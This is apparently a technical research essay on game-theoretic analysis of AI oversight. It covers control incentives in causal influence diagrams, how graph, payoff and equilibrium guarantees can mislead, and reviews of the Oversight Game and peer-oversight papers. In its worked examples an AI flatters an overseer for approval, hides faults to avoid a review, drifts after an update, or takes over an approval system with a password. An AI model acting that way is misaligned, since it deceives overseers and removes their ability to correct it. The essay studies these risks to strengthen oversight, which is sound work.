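Suppose the graph permits an incentive for the AI. By the single-agent result, some model with this graph has the incentive, with the overseer's decision treated as a chance node with fixed probabilities. We can turn this model into a game by letting the overseer make that decision and giving her a payoff of 0 whatever happens. Every policy is then a best response for her, including the one that reproduces the model's probabilities. If the AI plays an optimal policy against that one, neither side can gain by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the AI has the incentive. The criteria are therefore complete for the claim that an incentive exists in some equilibrium of some game with this graph.

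This is a weak result because it depends on an overseer who has no stake in her own work. The refinements don't help, since she is indifferent in every situation, including those that never arise. The models used to prove completeness can also require strange behaviour. In some of them, a node in the middle of a path must encode whether two random bits match. If that node is the overseer's decision, then in equilibrium she compares the bits and reports whether they match, though she has no reason to.

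The result becomes stronger if the overseer's payoff can depend directly on her decision and on everything she observes. When the model requires her to follow a deterministic rule, we can set her payoff to 1 if she follows it and 0 if she breaks it. She then strictly prefers to follow it in every situation, so the AI has the incentive at an equilibrium that doesn't rely on her indifference. For example, if she gains by blocking after a warning and approving otherwise, an AI that wants approval has a control incentive on her decision.

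In some graphs, the overseer's payoff has no connection to what she learns from the AI's action, so she can never have a strict reason to react to it. She also can't have strict preferences if the model requires her to randomise, because she must then be indifferent between at least two actions. These arguments don't establish exactly which graphs can produce an incentive when every other agent has strict preferences. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2023 that extending incentive analysis to several agents would not be trivial.

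### Why no graph guarantees an incentive

An overseer cannot establish from the graph alone that an AI has a particular incentive, such as a response incentive on her instructions. Any graph is compatible with the AI getting the same payoff whatever happens. In that case, every policy is optimal for the AI, so it has none of the four incentives at any profile.

An AI can lack a response incentive even when its payoff isn't constant. The report game has sensible payoffs, but its AI has no response incentive on safety when the overseer always approves. Some games do have an incentive in every equilibrium. One is the game where the approval-seeking AI gets a small bonus for accuracy and so has a control incentive on its overseer's decision, but we needed the payoffs to show this.

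The table shows what an analyst can conclude from the graph alone when the AI makes one decision and the game has at least one equilibrium.

| Claim about the incentive | Graph excludes it | Graph permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent at every profile | True for all numbers | False for some numbers |
| Present in some equilibrium | False for all numbers | True for some numbers, false for others |
| Present in every equilibrium | False for all numbers | False for some numbers |

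### The flattering report

The criteria for response incentives and value of control begin by deleting the AI's non-requisite information links. In a game, deleting the overseer's non-requisite links too can hide an incentive, even though the observations they carry can't help her.

Suppose an AI writes a report in either a plain or a flattering tone. Flattery takes extra work, which lowers the AI's payoff by 0.2. The overseer reads the report and approves the work by a fast route or a slow one. She gets 1 either way, while the AI gets 1 for fast approval and 0 for slow approval. Given her decision, the tone does not affect her payoff, so the link from tone to decision is non-requisite for her.

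She is indifferent, so any rule is a best response. The AI flatters her if doing so raises the chance of fast approval by more than 0.2. The table gives three of the equilibria.

| Overseer's rule | AI's tone | AI's payoff | AI's control incentive on her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only after flattery | Flattering | 0.8 | Yes |
| Always fast | Plain | 1 | No |
| Tosses a coin | Plain | 0.5 | No |

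In the first equilibrium, the AI would have got −0.2 instead of 0.8 if she had reacted as she does to a plain report. If the analyst deletes the link from tone to her decision, this equilibrium disappears. No path then runs from the tone to her decision, so by the criterion the analyst would wrongly conclude that the original game has no control incentive, and would also wrongly predict that the AI never flatters anyone in it.

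The deletion is easier to defend if she has a strict preference. If the slow route is worth 0.05 more to her, she would choose it after a flattering report too, and the first equilibrium disappears. If the fast route is worth 0.05 more, the first equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, because she never sees a plain report and so loses nothing by planning to take the slow route after one, but it is not subgame perfect.

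Even so, a real overseer might not notice a loss of 0.05. If the slow route is slightly better and she still rewards flattery, neither side can gain more than 0.05 by changing policy, so this pair of policies is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.05. An analyst who deletes the link is therefore assuming that she acts on every small preference, even in situations she has never faced. If she enjoys flattery for its own sake, the diagram should have an arrow from the tone to her payoff, which makes the link requisite.

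### Ignorable information

The flattering report is a small version of a problem in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008). Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable at a decision if the agent always has an optimal rule that doesn't use it, whatever the numbers in the game and whatever the other agents do. They prove that an observation is ignorable exactly when the agent's decision and its other observations d-separate it from the agent's own payoffs further down the graph. For a single observation, this is the condition for a non-requisite link.

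Milch and Koller recommend deleting links because games with many observations take too long to solve. In a version of Koller and Milch's road example, six landowners have plots in three rows of two. Each chooses one of three kinds of building after seeing how suitable the land is and what stands on every plot further north. An owner in the last row could face 3⁵ = 243 situations. After the recommended deletions, each owner considers only the land's suitability and the two nearest plots to the north, which leaves 27 situations.

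Milch and Koller call a set of deletions safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. If every agent has sufficient recall, deleting ignorable links one decision at a time is safe, but it can miss links that could be safely deleted together. In one example, a robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as a film star, who wants to avoid the robot, and both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign. Neither can safely ignore the sign while the other might be using it, so the stepwise method deletes nothing. But if both ignored it, neither would have a reason to start using it. To handle such cases, Milch and Koller give a second method that starts with no information links and adds back only those that an agent could use.

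Every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original game, but the original may have others that the smaller game lacks. In a third example, the star no longer minds the robot and just wants the better food. Only the robot knows which restaurant has it, and the robot still just wants to eat where the star eats. The star sees where the robot goes before choosing. In one equilibrium, the robot goes to the restaurant with the better food and the star follows.

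Suppose each gets 1 for achieving its goal and either restaurant is equally likely to have the better food. Both get 1 in this equilibrium. But if the star will follow it anyway, the robot does just as well by ignoring the food. The link from the food to the robot's decision is therefore ignorable, and the method deletes it. The star can then learn nothing about the food from the robot's choice, so the method also deletes the link from that choice to the star's decision. In every equilibrium that remains, the star gets only 0.5, while the robot gets between 0.5 and 1.

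Information counts as ignorable if the agent itself would lose nothing by ignoring it. The robot would lose nothing by ignoring its observation, but the star would lose half its payoff. Milch and Koller suggest that a better criterion would be whether anyone would care if the agent ignored the observation, and they leave the formal definition to future work. For the flattering report, such a criterion should keep the link from tone to overseer, because the AI cares whether she reacts to the tone.

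An analyst who safely deletes some of the overseer's links can therefore use the smaller game to find a control incentive for the AI, but not to rule one out. If the AI has a control incentive at an equilibrium of the smaller game, it has the same incentive in the original game, because the same strategies are an equilibrium there, with the overseer ignoring the deleted observations. But if the AI has no control incentive in any equilibrium of the smaller game, it may still have one in an equilibrium that the deletions removed. The reasoning patterns of Pfeffer and Gal have the same limitation.

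Deleting the AI's own non-requisite links is harmless when the analyst judges the AI's incentives with everyone else's policy fixed, because some best response ignores those links and the other agents can't react. The analyst should restore the links before examining another agent or solving the game, since other agents may depend on what the AI does with information it doesn't need. For example, the star depends on the robot to use what it knows about the food.

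The problem largely disappears when everyone has the same payoff. Suppose an AI and an overseer share a payoff and use the best pair of policies, and one agent has an ignorable observation. That agent has a policy that ignores the observation and does at least as well given the other's policy. The new pair is as good for both, so deleting the link from the observation to the agent's decision doesn't lower the best payoff they can reach, though it may remove other equilibria.

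### Values after everyone adapts

The criteria don't bound how much an agent gains or loses when everyone adapts. In the matching game, the criterion rules out any value of information about the state, yet the AI's payoff can rise from 0 to 1 once the overseer knows that the AI can see the state. If approval were worth 100 to the AI, the graph would be the same, but the payoff would rise to 100.

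With different payoffs, being able to see the state can leave the AI worse off. Suppose the overseer gets 2 for approving a match and −1 for approving a mismatch. If the AI can't see the state, half of its acts match, so she expects 0.5 from approving and always approves. The AI gets 1. If it can see the state, there is also an equilibrium in which it always picks the act that doesn't match and she always blocks, so it gets 0. The AI is indifferent between its acts in this equilibrium because she blocks whichever one it picks.

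A common payoff again makes the graph more informative. If the AI and the overseer share a payoff, adding an observation that would be non-requisite in the new diagram can't raise the payoff from their best pair of policies, by the argument about deleting links. The theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues gives a partial converse, because two agents with a common payoff have the same best policies as one agent who forgets things between decisions. If the diagram is soluble and the link from a chance variable survives repeated deletion, then observing that variable is valuable to the pair for some choice of numbers. The theorem doesn't cover the report game, because each side's best rule there depends on the other's.

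### Tracing how one rule affects another

Koller and Milch introduced strategic relevance to identify whose rule depends on whose, which shows where adaptation could matter. The overseer's rule is strategically relevant to the AI's if, in some game with the same graph, changing only her rule can make an optimal rule for the AI suboptimal. The definition excludes failures that the AI could fix by changing only what it does in situations that never arise.

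A graphical test determines, for every choice of numbers, whether the overseer's rule is strategically relevant to the AI's. The analyst gives the overseer's decision an extra parent, which represents her rule. The rule is relevant exactly when the AI's decision and observations do not d-separate this parent from the AI's payoffs downstream of its decision.

Hammond and colleagues extend the test to probabilities and payoff functions as well as decision rules, so an analyst can also ask whether an overseer needs to know how often tasks are unsafe. They also allow for different assumptions about how agents choose. Strategic relevance suits subgame-perfect equilibria. A plain best response only has to be good in situations that actually occur, so anything that changes which situations occur can change the set of best responses. For best responses, Hammond and colleagues prove that a rule is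 relevant if it passes the original test or if its extra parent is not d-separated from the agent's observations when nothing else is known.

In the job market game, the share of hard-working people is relevant to the worker's rule only in the second sense. It doesn't change what is best for a hard-working person who already knows how the hiring system behaves. But if nobody were hard-working, any plan for hard-working people would be part of a best response.

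The same method works for other assumptions about rationality. The analyst lists the probabilities that determine which rules an agent would accept, then uses d-separation to find out what could change those probabilities. For subgame perfection, these are the probabilities of the agent's payoffs given its decision and observations. For plain best responses, the analyst adds the probabilities of the observations.

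The table applies both tests to five oversight games. In each game, both tests give the same answer about whether the overseer's rule is relevant to the AI's.

| Game | AI's rule strategically relevant to hers | AI's rule relevant to her best responses | Her rule relevant to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattering report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check-in, progress hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
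| Check-in, progress visible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching game | Yes | Yes | No |

In the report game, the overseer needs to know the AI's rule even after she has read the report. The report is a collider, meaning that both the rule and the task's safety affect it, so what she can infer about safety from the report depends on the rule. The task's safety doesn't affect whether the tone is flattering, so once she has seen the tone, knowing how often the AI flatters wouldn't help her choose.

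The two versions of the check-in game show how a new information link can change these dependencies. While the AI's progress is hidden, the overseer has to work out how much the AI is likely to do, so each side's rule depends on the other's. Once she can see the progress, she needs to know only that, but the AI still needs to know her rule. This change lowered her payoff by 2, though an analyst couldn't have learned from the relevance tests how large the loss would be, or even that there would be one.

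In the matching game, nothing is relevant to the AI's decision rule because its act can't affect its payoff. But the AI's rule is relevant to her decision rule, and her decision determines the AI's payoff. Gaining information can therefore change what the AI does, which changes how she decides and thus the AI's payoff. The fixed-policy criterion misses this route because the middle step runs between decision rules and doesn't appear in the ordinary diagram.

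The fixed-policy criterion settles the re-solved value of information in one case, where every agent makes one decision and no directed path runs from the AI's decision to anything another agent observes or to another agent's payoff. Any path from the AI's rule must pass through its decision and follow the arrows out of it. A collider blocks the path, because no other agent observes the collider or any of its effects. The AI's rule is therefore irrelevant to the other agents' best responses.

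If the AI then gains an observation, the other players have the same equilibrium policies available as before. As long as they don't switch between those policies, the AI gains only the fixed-policy value, which is zero if the criterion rules out a positive value. This might apply to an AI deciding how to arrange its own temporary files. It will rarely apply to the work under review, because an overseer normally sees that work or has a stake in how it turns out.

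## How to state an oversight guarantee

An auditor who writes that "the AI has no incentive to influence its overseer" might mean that the incentive is impossible given the graph, absent from every equilibrium, absent from one particular equilibrium, or absent given the overseer's current behavior. Each claim needs different evidence, so a usable guarantee has to specify the agent, the variable, the type of incentive and the policies it covers. The wordings below, derived here from the published definitions, are for an instrumental control incentive under the fixed-policy reading.

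### Four wordings

| Guarantee | Wording | What to check | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | "In every game with this graph, at every policy profile, the AI has no control incentive on the overseer's decision." | No directed path runs from the AI's decision through hers to the AI's payoff, and the graph leaves out no real influence | A real influence, missing from the graph, that completes such a path |
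| Payoff | "In every Nash equilibrium of the game with these probabilities and payoffs, the AI has no control incentive on her decision." | The graph and the numbers are right, an equilibrium exists, and the search included randomised equilibria | One equilibrium with the incentive |
| Selected equilibrium | "In this equilibrium, or in every equilibrium that passes this refinement, the AI has no control incentive on her decision." | The same model, plus evidence that the agents play such an equilibrium | The incentive at a selected equilibrium, or behaviour that the selected equilibria exclude |
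| Measured policy | "While the overseer follows the rule measured on this date, the AI has no control incentive on her decision." | How she responds to everything the AI could do, including things it never does | A response that differs from the measured rule and matters to the AI |

The graph guarantee implies the other three. The payoff guarantee implies the selected-equilibrium guarantee for the same game, but it doesn't cover a real overseer who isn't playing an equilibrium. The measured-policy guarantee can hold for such an overseer, though it covers the fewest policies.

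One wording of a guarantee can be true of a system when the others are not. Suppose the overseer of the approval-seeking AI now inspects every task before deciding, but still sees the AI's report. She does best to approve safe tasks and block unsafe ones, whatever the AI reports. The graph still has a path from the report through her decision to the AI's payoff, so the auditor can't give a graph guarantee. A payoff guarantee would also be false. If the AI always reports "ok", she loses nothing by planning to block any safe task that comes with a warning, and this plan gives the AI a control incentive. Subgame perfection rules the plan out, because she would lose 1 by blocking a safe task if a warning did come. The auditor can therefore say that the AI has no control incentive in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

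Now suppose a faulty connection swaps "ok" and "warn" in 1% of reports. Every combination of safety and report then occurs whatever the AI does, so the overseer's best response is to ignore the report in every case. The payoff guarantee becomes true, but it depends on a very small loss. If the AI always reports "ok", safe tasks with a warning make up 0.7% of all tasks, so blocking them would cut her average payoff by only 0.007. An overseer who didn't notice this loss could restore the incentive by blocking these tasks. For a safe task, the AI would then get 0.99 by reporting "ok" and 0.01 by sending a warning.

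For a measured-policy guarantee, the auditor has to find out how she handles safe tasks that come with warnings, perhaps by planting some without telling her. Tests can't show that she never blocks one, but if she approves 299 in a row, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that she blocks fewer than 1% of them, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the rate is below 1%, the AI gains less than 0.01 on a safe task by reporting "ok" instead of sending a warning. Stating this bound is more accurate than claiming that the incentive is absent. The auditor needs a similar test for unsafe tasks.

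### Cutting the overseer's view of the report

The most direct way to get a graph guarantee is to remove a link. Suppose the designers stop showing the overseer the report in the original report game, where she and the AI share a payoff. Then no path runs from the AI's report to her decision, so the AI has no control incentive on that decision at any profile.

The overseer now has to treat every task alike. Since 70% of tasks are safe, she approves them all, and both get 0.7. With the report, they could have got 1. If she was already ignoring the reports, the change doesn't lower their payoffs at first, but they can no longer move to the truthful equilibrium.

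| | Report visible, truthful equilibrium | Report visible, always approves | Report hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to both | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AI's control incentive on her decision | Yes | No | No |
| AI's value of control over her decision | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| AI's gain from deciding with what it knows | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last two rows differ because, under value of control, the AI can replace only the rule that turns her inputs into a decision. Once the report is hidden, she has no inputs, so a new rule could only approve, block or choose at random. None of these gives more than 0.7, so the value of control is 0. But if the AI could make the decision itself, it would use its own observation of the task's safety and get 1, a gain of 0.3.

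Looking only at value of control could mislead an auditor. For an overseer who always approved, hiding the report lowers the AI's value of control from 0.3 to 0, but the AI would still gain as much by taking over the decision. Starting from the truthful equilibrium, hiding the report raises that gain from 0 to 0.3.

This gain is not an incentive within the model, because the AI has no action that would let it take over. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites an earlier description of value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable. If the real AI can obtain the password to the approval system, however, it can take control itself. In this game the overseer would also gain from the takeover, because she and the AI share a payoff, but she could not rely on that with an AI whose goals differed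 from hers.

### How a sound guarantee can mislead

The soundness proof assumes that the diagram is right, and data from normal operation may not reveal a missing arrow. Suppose an overseer always approves after "ok" and blocks after a warning, and the AI gets a payoff of 1 for each approval. An analyst could draw an arrow to the AI's payoff from the report and omit the one from the overseer's decision. This diagram predicts the correct payoff for every policy the AI might adopt, but it wrongly rules out a control incentive on the overseer's decision.

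Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram with an arrow missing in this way can still count as causal under an older, weaker definition by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter. The analyst could find the missing arrow in the example by reversing some of the overseer's decisions after the reports are in and seeing whether the AI's payoff changes. This test wouldn't help if training has given the AI a goal other than the payoff in the diagram, because the analyst would be checking paths to the wrong node.

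A diagram may also cover too short a period. Suppose an overseer approves every task without seeing the AI's work, so the diagram of a single task has no path from the work to her decision. At the end of each quarter, she learns how many faults have been found and decides whether to require a slow review of the next quarter's tasks. The AI's utility is 100 in a quarter without the review and 50 in a quarter with it. Hiding its faults for a quarter lowers its utility by 5. If visible faults would make her start the review, the AI gets 95 + 100 = 195 over two quarters by hiding them in the first, and 100 + 50 = 150 by leaving them visible.

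The AI influences the overseer through her later choice of a rule. The guarantee for a single task is still true, since nothing the AI does to that task affects her decision about it. To find the incentive, the analyst has to extend the diagram to cover the whole period in which the AI's payoff depends on present conduct, and add each later choice of rule as a decision node. The diagram then shows a path from hidden faults to her next rule to the AI's payoff.

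The behaviour of both sides may also change after deployment. A graph guarantee covers every profile, so it still holds at a new equilibrium, but the overseer can be much worse off there. In the matching game, she approves or blocks an act that she can't see, and the AI wants approval. The graph excludes a control incentive on her decision. Suppose the AI matches the state every time during testing and she approves everything, so she gets 1. The AI is indifferent between its acts, so it has no reason to keep matching the state. If it ignores the state after an update, only half of its acts match, and her payoff falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. When she notices, she blocks everything and gets 0, which is another equilibrium.

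Such a change can make a selected-equilibrium guarantee false or irrelevant. A measured-policy guarantee no longer applies once the overseer changes her rule, so the guarantee should list the events that require a new test, such as a model update, a new reviewer or new instructions to reviewers.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, give a guarantee that depends on payoffs. They add a control layer around a trained agent whose policy stays fixed. At each step, the trained agent proposes an action. An AI player then chooses to "play" (act without permission) or "ask", while a human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, a correction procedure can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

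The human can't override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati choose this design to study what would make an AI defer voluntarily. Their main concern is passive loss of control, in which people trust a system too much or can't keep up with its decisions, rather than an AI that sets out to subvert its overseer.

Their first theorem relies on two assumptions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single function Φ, called the potential, tracks both players' incentives as the game moves from state to state. If one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's expected utility equals the change in Φ. We can then write the two expected utilities as

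V_AI = Φ + U_AI and V_H = Φ + U_H,

where U_AI depends only on the human's policy and U_H only on the AI's. The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. In other words, the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

By the theorem, if the AI gains by switching from ask to play in one state, the switch can't make the human worse off. U_AI doesn't depend on the AI's own policy, so the AI's gain must come from a rise in Φ. The human's expected utility changes by the same amount plus the change in U_H, which is not negative.

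The theorem relies heavily on the potential assumption. Consider a single step in which each player bears only its own costs of asking or overseeing. Suppose correcting the proposed action is worth a to the AI and h to the human, before those costs. If we move through the four combinations of choices and return to the start, the changes in Φ must sum to zero. The costs cancel and leave h − a = 0, so the correction must be worth the same to both. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that gains from an action the human would want to stop.

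Overman and Bayati also describe a protocol in which the only correction is shutdown and the proposed action can be worth more to the human than to the AI. They say it meets both assumptions without a shared reward. But in a single-step version, the same calculation shows that a potential exists only if the action is worth the same to both.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments. This shared reward falls by a penalty λ for each unsafe action, by c_ask for each request, and by c_over for each choice to oversee. The first theorem then follows immediately, because the AI's gain is also the human's.

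Their second theorem concerns joint policies that never take an unsafe action from a given starting state. If any exist, one with the lowest expected oversight cost is an equilibrium among them, meaning neither player can gain by changing its own policy in a way that keeps the system safe. The theorem doesn't establish that the players will reach this equilibrium. The table shows the shared payoff for one dangerous step with λ = 50 and both costs set to 0.1, the values from their first experiment.

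| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also one for the AI to play and the human to trust. If the human never oversees, asking only loses 0.1, and if the AI never asks, overseeing only loses 0.1. A larger penalty doesn't remove the unsafe equilibrium, because neither player can prevent the penalty alone. But the unsafe equilibrium is easy to escape, because the AI does better by asking once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time.

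The second theorem is therefore a selected-equilibrium guarantee. The first covers every policy profile, like a graph guarantee, but needs assumptions about payoffs. It is closest to a payoff guarantee that extends beyond equilibria, except that it rules out harm from a certain kind of change, with the human's policy held fixed, rather than an incentive.

Overman and Bayati give weaker results for when the assumptions fail. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a change in play that benefits the AI can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to later steps. This bound can be too loose to be useful. In an experiment with unequal costs, κ is 0.5 and the gridworld's discount factor is 0.99, so the bound is 200, four times the penalty of 50 for a safety violation.

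They also calculate how large λ must be for every best joint policy to be safe. If every unsafe joint policy causes a violation with probability at least η, the threshold is (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η). With the gridworld's costs, this is 20/η, so a penalty of 50 is enough only if η is above 0.4. In a task of limited length, no positive η works if players can randomise, because they could take the unsafe route with arbitrarily small probability. The proof also counts every violation at its full penalty, although the game discounts later ones.

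### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the trained agent crossed a 10-by-12 grid by a route it had learned before the researchers added lava in three places. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so a correction was a random choice among the safe moves. The AI and the human learned separately from the shared reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. When only the AI lost reward for asking (0.05) and only the human lost reward for overseeing (0.5), the AI asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, again without violations.

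The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants with access to tools. In one, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Completing the task adds 30 to utility. Granting access to the wrong guests has an 80% chance of subtracting 40, and choosing the duration without checking has a 75% chance of subtracting another 40, so never asking gives an average of 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Asking and overseeing at every step gives about −18, because each joint check subtracts 6. Checking only the two risky steps gives between 10.5 and 12.6 by the paper's stated values, although the paper reports about 21.

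Two separately fine-tuned copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human. The researchers trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The table shows the averages for the ten successful runs that the paper reports.

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These results show that separate learning can find the safe equilibrium, but the starting point was favourable. Both models had instructions to be careful with risky or ambiguous steps, and both already intervened at about 85% of risky steps when training began. A human who had stopped overseeing could leave the AI with no reason to ask. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because a language model played the human. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

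### Peer oversight

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies a guarantee that depends on who controls each decision. It models a mechanism as a graph of possible situations, some of which are harmful end points. At most one agent controls each decision. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided all harm whatever the others did. A mechanism has k-oversight if each harmful outcome it can reach has at least k responsible agents.

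In their example, three factories share three lakes, A, B and C. Each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes available to it, and two loads in one lake kill its fish. The factories act in order and can see earlier choices. If the first uses lake A and the second uses lake C, the third can only choose between A and C, so fish will die. Nobody is responsible, because the third factory can't prevent this and neither of the others could have guaranteed a safe outcome alone. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always ensure that the three loads go to different lakes. That company is then responsible whenever fish die, and the mechanism has 1-oversight.

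Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. Their polynomial-time method finds such a division or shows that none exists. It gives each situation a level, where level 0 means that harm is inevitable. From any higher level, a single move can lower the level by at most one, and the agent in charge always has a move that doesn't lower it. If every starting point is at level k or above, the method assigns all the decisions at level 1 to one agent, those at level 2 to another, and so on up to k. Any route to harm must pass through all of these levels, so each agent gets a chance to stop it.

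These definitions don't assume an equilibrium. They contain no payoffs or probabilities and depend only on what an agent could do against every possible choice by the others. So k-oversight resembles a graph guarantee in scope, but it assumes that agents can see what situation they are in. In the report game, an overseer who sees only a report can be sure of avoiding harm only by blocking every task.

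The method exposes a weakness in the Oversight Game's interface. Suppose the proposed action at some step is harmful, and the AI chooses first, with the human seeing its choice. If the AI plays, the human can't stop the harm. The AI couldn't have guaranteed safety by asking either, because the human might have trusted it. Nobody is responsible, so the step lacks even 1-oversight. If instead the AI can propose or drop the action, and the human can approve or veto any proposal, each can prevent the harm alone, so the step has 2-oversight.

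Being able to prevent harm doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. If the AI and the human each gain 1 from the harmful action and nothing otherwise, proposing and approving it is an equilibrium, even with 2-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that 2-oversight protects against a single rogue agent and (k + 1)-oversight against k colluding ones. This is right only if the remaining responsible agent recognises the danger and acts on it. An auditor could use their method to check which agents can stop the harm, then examine incentives to find out whether those agents would.

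### Are graph guarantees worth having?

A graph guarantee is attractive mainly because it needs few assumptions. An analyst can check it from a design document before anyone trains the AI, without estimating payoffs or predicting an equilibrium. It also continues to hold if the overseer or the value of an approval changes, as long as the same things affect the same payoffs.

Each missing arrow is arguably a strong assumption, since it means that one variable has no direct effect on another. But engineers can often make it true, for example by keeping the AI and the overseer's tools on separate systems or by excluding her scores from later training. It is harder to verify what a trained AI values or which equilibrium it expects.

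A more serious objection is that a graph guarantee may rule out useful channels. For example, an AI trained on human ratings has a path from its output through the rater's judgement to its reward. Removing such a path in the report game lowered both sides' payoffs by 0.3.

Sometimes the designers can instead remove the path from the overseer's decision to the AI's payoff. Suppose they give the AI a reward of 1 for every accurate report, whether or not she approves the task, and an independent inspector later checks every task. The AI then does best by reporting truthfully. She sees the reports, blocks after warnings and gets a payoff of 1. Her decision doesn't affect the AI's payoff, so the AI has no control incentive on it at any profile. The designers have to pay for the inspections, which must include the tasks she blocked. If the inspector checks only approved tasks, her decision affects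 whether the AI can earn the reward, which restores the path.

The graph also doesn't show how large an incentive is, but we can limit its size if we know the most that her decision can change the AI's payoff. If that amount is c, the AI can gain at most c by influencing her decision, at every profile. In the flattering-report game, flattery lowers the AI's payoff by 0.2 and fast approval raises it by 1. If the designers reduce the value of fast approval to 0.1, the AI never gains by flattering her, whatever rule she follows. The same reduction would discourage an AI from doing the checks it needs to write an accurate warning if those checks lower its payoff by 0.2, so the designers would have to reward that work separately.
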